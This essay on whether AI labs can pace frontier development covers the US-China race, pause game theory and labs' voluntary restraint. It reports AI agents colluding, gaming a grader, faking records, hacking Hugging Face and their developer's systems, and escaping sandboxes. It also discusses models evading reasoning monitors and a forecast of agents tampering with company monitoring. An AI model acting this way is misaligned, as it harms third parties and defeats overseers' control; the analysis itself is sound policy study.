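The China objection is that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers will overtake them. Amodei accepts a version of it. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much time as American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thinks those projects would take risks that American companies are careful to prevent. He fears that even if they avoided disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

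Suppose the United States is six months ahead and developers in both countries normally advance at the same speed. If American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers continue at normal speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after twelve months. By then the Americans have made six months' progress in twelve months, a delay of six months. The total delay would also be six months if they slowed to 80% of normal speed, which would use up the lead in 30 months, or stopped completely, which would use it up in six.

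This matches a result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When every team knows everyone's capability, a team that leads by Δ can choose a safety level of Δ/*e* (up to complete safety) without being overtaken, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, the follower will take any risk to avoid losing, so the leader's safety level can only equal its lead. At *e* = 0.5, the safety level can be twice the lead, because the follower would rather let the leader win safely than take the risks needed to overtake. Amodei's limit is therefore right if the Chinese government would consider an American victory as bad as a disaster, and too strict otherwise.

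Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America's research lead over China is a few months. He thinks the real American advantage is compute, with the United States having about nine times as much as China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

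More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. In the example, the American lab would therefore still work at 95% of the Chinese lab's speed after halving its own. Its six-month lead would shrink by a twentieth of a month each month and last ten years.

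That is probably too optimistic. If American labs were advancing almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing quickly, yet it is still only a few months. Catching up may be easier than leading, since a follower can see which methods worked. China could also pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls could fail.

Racing can also cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, American developers might lose little or no speed overall.

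Bauschard objects that a "lead in AI" could mean many things. The United States might have the best model while China has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. A slightly better model is not enough to produce drones, which also need minerals, factories and trained engineers. His objection is reasonable, and it supports slowing, because a country could lose a six-month lead in models without losing a war. Parrack estimates that even if the models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China.

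Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey the Chinese government while warning that it may escape human control. This is less convincing, because the passage he quotes considers both possibilities. His stronger argument is that if the United States had a very large lead and Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, China might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the lead became permanent.

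A country that uses up its whole lead also ends up in a close race. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because fear of the other side would make both abandon caution. It would then make sense to save the lead until AI is close to superintelligence. Gan's model supports this to some extent, since he assumes that three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three of the 18 months. But saving the lead only helps if it lasts that long, and China could take much of it overnight by stealing a model's weights. Parrack thinks American labs are not on course to prevent such a theft, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

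Most safety rules would barely reduce America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would cost American developers perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. It adds that most people who want a full pause want China to pause as well. The China objection is therefore strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which few people propose.

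### Whether followers slow when the leader does

If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow somewhat too, because they learn from American models. The example has so far assumed that they would keep their speed. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that Chinese firms distill from closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The Decoder reports that Anthropic also attributes Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier to smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, since it wants tighter controls on both chips and distillation, but copying would explain why America's large advantage in compute hasn't produced a larger lead.

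If Chinese developers lose half as much speed as American ones, then when the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese drop to three-quarters. The Americans' six-month lead then lasts 24 months instead of twelve, which allows them a total delay of twelve months instead of six. In general, if followers slow down by a fraction *k* of the leader's slowdown, a lead of *L* months allows a total delay of *L*/(1 − *k*) months. If *k* were 0.8, a six-month lead would allow a delay of two and a half years.

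Nobody has measured *k*. *America First* calls it very plausible that pacing in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere, but it relies on one researcher's rough estimates and describes this as speculation. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, even though the labs do not copy each other. He warns that their response depends on how the prize is structured.

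A follower that relies on copying also has trouble overtaking. It can get close to the leader with few resources, but going further takes original research, which requires compute that China lacks. Letting a rival catch up is therefore less dangerous than the example suggests, as long as the leader can speed up again when the rival draws level. This is less reassuring if AI does most of the research by then. A follower whose models were almost as good could start its own recursive self-improvement, and a small difference in timing might matter a great deal.

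American developers could slow their followers further by releasing models later, since nobody can distill a model through its public service before it is released. But a company that kept its best models private could also race in secret, and Fudenberg and Koh find pacing hardest to sustain in that situation. Later release would therefore help most if outside evaluators could check what the company was building.

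China might also agree to slow down, but it would want something in return. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the follower needs to fear disaster more than the leader does before it will pause. Contacts between the two governments do not yet address the problem. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the United States planned in October to propose an emergency notification system for AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue that Bessent described in November covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development.

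## Whether the alarm can come in time

Developers in a stag hunt can stop racing once all of them believe the danger is great enough and trust the others to stop too. Premise 4 is that this belief will come too late for anyone to act on it. Testing this premise requires distinguishing when AI becomes dangerous, when the people in charge believe it is, and when slowing no longer helps.

Different responses to an alarm need different amounts of warning. A company can stop its own training run in a day. Several companies might need months to agree on common limits, and governments might need years to negotiate a treaty with inspections. A late alarm could therefore leave too little time for a treaty but enough for companies to stop.

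### How AI research by AI shortens the time

Recursive self-improvement leaves less time between the alarm and the point where slowing stops helping. Suppose 24 months of research at today's speed separate the two. If AI's help doubles the speed of research every six months, developers will finish that work in about eleven and a half months. If the speed doubles every three months, they will finish in about eight months.

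AI developers published a good deal in 2026 about how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

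In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

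Speeding up part of the work speeds up the whole by much less, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If writing code were half of AI research and became eight times as fast, research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Amdahl's law also explains how a sudden jump could follow years of modest gains. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, research could go at most five times as fast, because the other 20% would still take people as long as before. At 95% the limit is twenty times, and at 99% it is a hundred. The last few tasks therefore matter most, and they mostly require judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run next. Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Its best model proposed a better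 next step in 51% of them in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when the researcher's next step was already good, the models improved on it only about 20% of the time.

thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who expects full automation to bring a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. Research would have to go 90 to 180 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that could happen only if everything AI cannot hurry, including the wait for training runs to finish, made up about 1% or less of the work today. This seems unlikely to happen soon, but premise 4 does not need it. In the example where two years shrank to less than one, research was not quite four times as fast even at the end.

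Faster progress would matter less if developers could always tell when a model was becoming dangerous. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they act. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that this method is gradually becoming less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write. Developers may therefore notice a danger later, while faster progress leaves them less time to respond.

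### The attack on Hugging Face

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. It can make people believe in the danger sooner if they notice and understand the incident. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of whether warning shots work.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI later let three outside investigators study what happened, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate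 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

These agents already had a way to produce the right answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, because they expected it to detect their cheating. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained entries that agents had faked.

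Some features of the test made trouble more likely. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the test OpenAI had switched off that model's usual filters against hacking. But developers will keep testing unreleased models with their safeguards off.

OpenAI was slow to find out what its agents were doing. They had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had also broken into its own research systems and shut down part of its training infrastructure in response.

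Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told top executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If this account is right, then, as premise 4 predicts, commercial pressure delayed the response even though employees had seen the danger.

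The investigation also shows how hard an alarm can be to interpret. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents' behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. Anyone deciding whether to slow down would want to know all of this. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

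In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says the world may not get another warning shot this clear. The agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, and she thinks they could easily have hidden more from people if they had wanted to. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models and tamper with the company's monitoring while the company handed more of its work to AI. By the time anyone in charge believed there was a problem, slowing down might no longer help. This forecast is about ability, and she thinks agents would try it only if their motives worsened by about as much again as they did in the six months before the attack.

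### Who changed their position

The attack helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, and within about two months several others who run AI development had done the same. Pachocki wrote that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman called for American regulation and an agreement between the United States and China. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further and argued that the situation had become so dangerous that a lab should stop even if no others did, because this would make it easier for them to follow. thezvi, who quotes Irving, did not yet agree but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

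Others did not change their positions. Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can" (quoted from The Guardian in Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*). Trump and China both dismissed the warnings, according to the Israeli news report *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* (אדלסון, 2026). Perrigo reports that Nvidia and dozens of other companies responded to the attack by forming an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. They saw the attack as a reason to give defenders more AI, while many safety advocates feared that openly released models would soon be able to carry out similar attacks.

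Part of this disagreement would remain even if nobody had money at stake. Suppose everyone agrees that such an attack is ten times as likely in a world where people will lose control of AI as in a world where they will not. Someone who had put the chance of losing control at 10% should raise it to about 53%, but someone who had put it at 1% should raise it only to about 9%. No warning shot could have addressed Bessent's reason for racing, which is what China would do.

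Events other than the attack also changed minds. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the Trump administration's more cautious approach to two directives in early June, a month before the attack. In early September, shortly before Amodei's essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and some of the company's leaders spoke of the arrival of AGI. Without that release and the acceleration over the summer, the attack might have had less effect.

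Premise 4 therefore seems wrong about when the leaders of AI companies start to worry. They asked to slow down before anyone had built superintelligence, while AI was making their companies enormous sums. The premise may still be right that they have too little time. If slowing stops helping in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher, they would have 18 months from Amodei's essay. That could be enough for a handful of companies to agree on limits, but it would be very short for a treaty. Anthropic points out that arms-control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades of building trust and developing ways to verify compliance.

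### Slowing early or slowing late

Amodei defends waiting until 2026 by arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying. The history of safety research gives him some support. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and relied largely on theory and toy examples. Pachocki adds that some of the most useful safety methods came out of general AI progress. For example, developers could not read models' reasoning until they had built models that reason in writing.

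Some people who welcomed the 2023 letter agreed that a six-month pause would have achieved little directly. thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, expected a pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He valued it almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent that would make later cooperation easier. So he and Amodei disagree more about whether people can slow down late without having practised than about what researchers could have learned in those six months.

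Suppose a month of slowing just before AI becomes critically capable is worth five times as much as a month of slowing in 2023. Then waiting is the better plan if late slowing is more than a fifth as likely to happen as early slowing. Someone who accepts premise 4 may think late slowing is much less likely than that, in which case they should regret the missed chance to slow in 2023 even if Amodei is right about the models.

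Developers are more likely to slow down late if they have prepared for it, which is why employees of frontier developers asked for preparation in July 2026. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their statement. Anthropic says developers would have to settle in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need a way to check that their rivals had stopped, which is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. If they start only when a test shows that a model is dangerous, they may not finish in time.

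Calling for a slowdown too early could also make people less willing to listen later. This does not seem to have happened after the 2023 campaign for a pause. The campaign failed and no disaster followed, but three years later slowing down had far more support inside the industry.

### Whether a pause would only store up progress

During a pause on training, manufacturers can still make chips and researchers can still find better methods. The overhang objection is that these gains pile up unused, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run quadruples every year. Without a pause, developers might train a model with four times today's compute after one year and another with sixteen times after two, and could study the smaller model before building the larger. After a two-year pause, they could go straight to the larger model.

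In this example, AI ends the two years no more capable than it would have been anyway, and researchers have had longer to study today's models. But they have missed the chance to learn from the model in between, which could be a serious loss because models can start to misbehave in new ways within months. Cotra recalls that six months before the July attack, a typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test or looking up the answers.

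The objection is strongest against a short pause that restricts only training. A rule could prevent the leap after a pause by limiting each new model to four times the compute of the last and requiring six months of testing before the next, so developers would still have to build and study the models in between. Governments could also limit the supply of chips so that fewer pile up. They would have reason to do this early, because once AI does most of the research, spare chips can run more AI researchers, and the leap could be much larger.

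OpenAI has published some evidence of what happens to compute when a developer restricts work on a model. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute going to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the compute going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total compute in the work OpenAI measured fell by only about 2%.

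So the chips stayed in use during the restrictions. This should not reassure people who want to slow AI much, because experiments on other models may produce discoveries that speed up the next one. One week at one company is also weak evidence about a pause of several years. But it suggests that a pause on one class of models would achieve more if it came with rules about how developers use the freed compute. thezvi likes the idea of reserving a minimum share of it for alignment and safety work, though he admits that it would be hard to define what counts.

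## What AI companies have given up on their own

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, although no law required it to. If companies sometimes slow down without being forced to, premise 2 is wrong to assume that all their interests favor speed. But companies can also describe something as restraint when they would have done it anyway. Here, restraint counts as voluntary only if a company gives up something it could have kept. A developer that postpones a model because it doesn't work yet, for example, does not meet this standard.

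Most of what AI companies said about slowing in 2026 fails this test. Companies give up almost nothing by signing a letter, and they give up nothing by making a promise until keeping it becomes inconvenient. A company's record on old promises is therefore better evidence than the wording of new ones. The best evidence is what companies stopped doing, and for how long.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote in November that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The two pauses were separate. An Associated Press story carried by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, describes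 the September pause as the second in three months.

The summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

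The September pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to look up information got out of its restricted training environment. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped work on its latest models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

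| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Attack on Hugging Face | Escape on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use by the latest models |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Six days from the announcement |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and paid access for programmers |

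The September pause is better evidence of restraint than the July one. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own research systems, and almost any company would stop to repair that. OpenAI considered the September escape less serious and could have just closed the gap and continued the training run. But it also abandoned the run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch also failed, which would worry even a company that cared only about its own equipment.

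During the pause, OpenAI built offline training environments and had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the agents found, including new routes to the internet, ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that confine the programs inside them) and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. A short pause can therefore do more than send a signal, at least when engineers can find and fix the problem in days.

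How much the companies gave up is harder to judge. Together the two pauses lasted about 20 days, or 5.5% of a year, and much other work continued. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the freed compute went to other models. Monitoring attracted less attention but may mean giving up more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference (running of models) it monitors. A fixed number of chips can therefore do about a sixth less of that work (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%) for as long as the monitoring lasts.

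OpenAI also kept releasing products. Astra went on sale in early September, less than four weeks after the company decided the model might have critical hacking abilities. Around the same time, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's customers do not seem to have minded the pauses. Both fell in the third quarter of 2026, when, in Mowshowitz's view, Astra's strength helped slow Anthropic's growth. If a developer slowed down alone and kept its customers and investors, that would be strong evidence against premise 2. But 20 days is too short to test this properly, because customers buy finished models, and a delay in training reaches them only months later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)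 reports that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought it would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to keep people in charge.

### The share sale that OpenAI put off

In an interview released on 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Berkowitz, he said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. While it waits, OpenAI goes without the money a public sale could raise. Anthropic's sale raised an enormous sum two months later.

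But OpenAI had other ways to raise money, and was seeking private investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion that month. It also had other reasons to wait, because it would have had to explain the July attack to buyers in a prospectus, and by mid-November California had sued the company over the attack. Safety work may well have been Altman's main reason, but ordinary financial caution explains the delay almost as well. The delay also doesn't slow the development of any model unless OpenAI runs short of money.

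Karpf applied the same test to Amodei, writing that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A company can sell shares and still develop AI carefully, so this proves little about what Amodei believes. But it does show that Anthropic did not make a sacrifice that its main rival made, or at least said it was making.

### Anthropic's smaller steps

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its own models had escaped badly configured test environments, 北京商报 reports. Britain's AI Security Institute separately documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and they included attempts to create fake online identities.

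The company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing the setup of some reinforcement-learning environments and pausing non-essential training. It gave up the product work those engineers would otherwise have done, but pausing only non-essential training let it keep the training that matters most to its lead. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had also disclosed a training delay.

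In his November essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He called this an experiment and a "first small step". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how small the commitment was. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop and offers to slow to 85. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from AI that reaches a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

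The delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a two-week wait sets the work back by about 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed, they lose seven days.

The 14-day wait does little now, but it could slow development a good deal if recursive self-improvement were well under way. If developers needed each model's help to build the next, the wait would limit them to 26 generations a year. That is far faster than today's pace, but far slower than the daily leaps that Hammond expects from full automation. The limit would hold only if Anthropic still kept to the rule when it had the most to lose by waiting.

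Whether two weeks is a sensible start or an insult depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

### Embedded evaluators and the race to the top

Anthropic also committed to admitting embedded evaluators, whose job includes checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and reporting incidents. Amodei made the commitment on 12 September without waiting for rivals, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

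The money involved is trivial. Karpf mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Ten evaluators on that salary would cost $4 million a year, an amount Anthropic earned about every half-hour in the third quarter. The company mainly gives up privacy. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

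Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf also quotes a critic who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

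This objection is stronger against relying on evaluators to slow development than against relying on them for information. METR and Redwood found a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring even though they had no power to stop the company. But a developer that can withdraw access may do so just when the findings are worst, which is when the public most needs them.

Amodei offers evaluators as part of what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. He says this means showing that a good practice is possible and letting market pressure spread it, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested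 in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

This is Amodei's account of his own success, but OpenAI's response on evaluators gives it some support. Berkowitz reports that within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would admit them too. According to Amodei, the accord that Trump made with the companies later that month recommended similar steps.

A slower pace would be much harder to spread this way. A rival that also lets in evaluators loses some privacy and may win over a few engineers, whose pay, as Karpf points out, can reach eight or nine figures. A rival that copies a six-month delay may lose much of its market, and attracting recruits would not make up for that. If it doesn't delay, it gains customers from the company that did. The race to the top is therefore poorly suited to slowing development, because it works best for practices that put little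 business at risk.

### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required the company to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

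The image of the mast works against Anthropic, which gave up its pledge to stop because of the pressure the pledge was supposed to resist. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A pledge to stop is useful in the same way, because a company can expect to be tempted to continue when its rivals are moving fast.

The company has since been consistent about its reasons. In June it argued that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). This is a fair description of a stag hunt, and the company's decision may have been right. But the same reasoning makes a company's promise to stop alone, however sincere, weak evidence that it will.

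OpenAI's commitments are vaguer, which makes them easier to keep. *Our principles* says the company expects periods in which it will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before proceeding. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, during the second pause and three days before it resumed training. The paper proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use, as an "aspirational north star".

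OpenAI had also said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It kept its word by adding some, but it alone judged whether they were enough. It expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

### The staff letter and the calls of 12 September

The letter on pacing had 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta when it appeared on 28 July. Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, was among the signatories, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

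The letter is useful evidence of what people inside the industry believe, though it doesn't count as restraint because it did not commit any company to anything. More than a thousand of them agreed that their own work might need to slow down, although many probably own shares that would lose value if it did.

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. in Washington on 12 September. An hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Amodei and Altman each made one concrete commitment, to admit evaluators.

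Such a statement can be a poor predictor of what its signers do next. Musk signed the 2023 open letter and launched xAI a few months later. Pachocki published his own call for slowdowns just after OpenAI launched Astra, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* points out. In the ten weeks after the endorsements, OpenAI sought new investment and Anthropic carried out its record share sale.

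Some of this is consistent with wanting everyone to slow down, since a company that expects to keep racing until there is an agreement needs money in the meantime. But Anthropic's spending commitments of nearly $900 billion suggest that its managers do not expect to slow down much.

In November Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In the same essay, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They did not say where the first of their proposed limits should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

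### Concern, favourable rules or publicity

Company leaders may talk about slowing because they are worried, because they want rules that favour them, or because it makes good publicity. A person or company can have several of these motives at once, but they tend to lead to different behaviour.

If companies mainly want publicity, they should choose gestures that sacrifice little, announce them loudly and avoid admitting anything embarrassing. In BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, experts interviewed by the Russian business station took roughly this view of the September pause, doubting that OpenAI would let competitors gain time. There is also some evidence that a principled stand can help a company commercially. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's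 *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. A warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capabilities.

But much of what OpenAI disclosed was bad publicity. It told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it announced the September pause within hours of revealing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It disclosed the two-week halt in reinforcement learning only once the halt had ended, though a company looking for attention would have announced it at the start. Bonta accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its incidents. If he is right, it hid some bad news and admitted the rest, and neither was likely to win it customers.

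Semafor offers a better commercial explanation, that "safety is the product": OpenAI cannot last if its products are unreliable, so it has to stop and fix agents that go rogue. This explains the summer pause well and implies that commercial interest sometimes favours slowing, but only for problems that customers or victims can see, and only until they are fixed.

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture long before he dared it to slow down alone, and others have defended the charge. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's September essay made the case for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei's worry is genuine but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to do testing that Anthropic already does.

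Karpf has a point about relative costs, since a company that already has testing teams pays less to comply with a testing rule than a rival that has to build them. But the capture argument also implies that a company will ask for rules that are light on itself, and Anthropic's proposals fit that less well. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators and disclose incidents. Fines would depend on global revenue (Quartz, 2026). If the fine were 1%, Anthropic would pay about $680 million at its third-quarter revenue rate, while a start-up with sales of $5 million would pay $50,000. Anthropic also wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict, whereas a company that wanted light regulation would have asked for a weak national law that overrode the states.

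The leaders may instead have wanted to prevent harsher regulation. On 12 September the midterm elections were 52 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This explanation fits the timing of what the leaders did in September, but not the staff letter or the summer pause, which came before that week's alarm in Congress. It also doesn't explain why Amodei proposed binding speed limits in November, when the White House had already settled for a voluntary accord.

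A company that is really worried about AI should sometimes give something up when it could have got away with not doing so. The September pause fits this best, along with the abandoned training run. But even a worried company shouldn't be expected to stop for long on its own, because a developer in a stag hunt keeps racing until it trusts the others to slow down. Anthropic's two-week wait and its dropped pledge are roughly what one would expect from people who are at least as worried about losing their lead as they are about AI. OpenAI makes the same argument when it says that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

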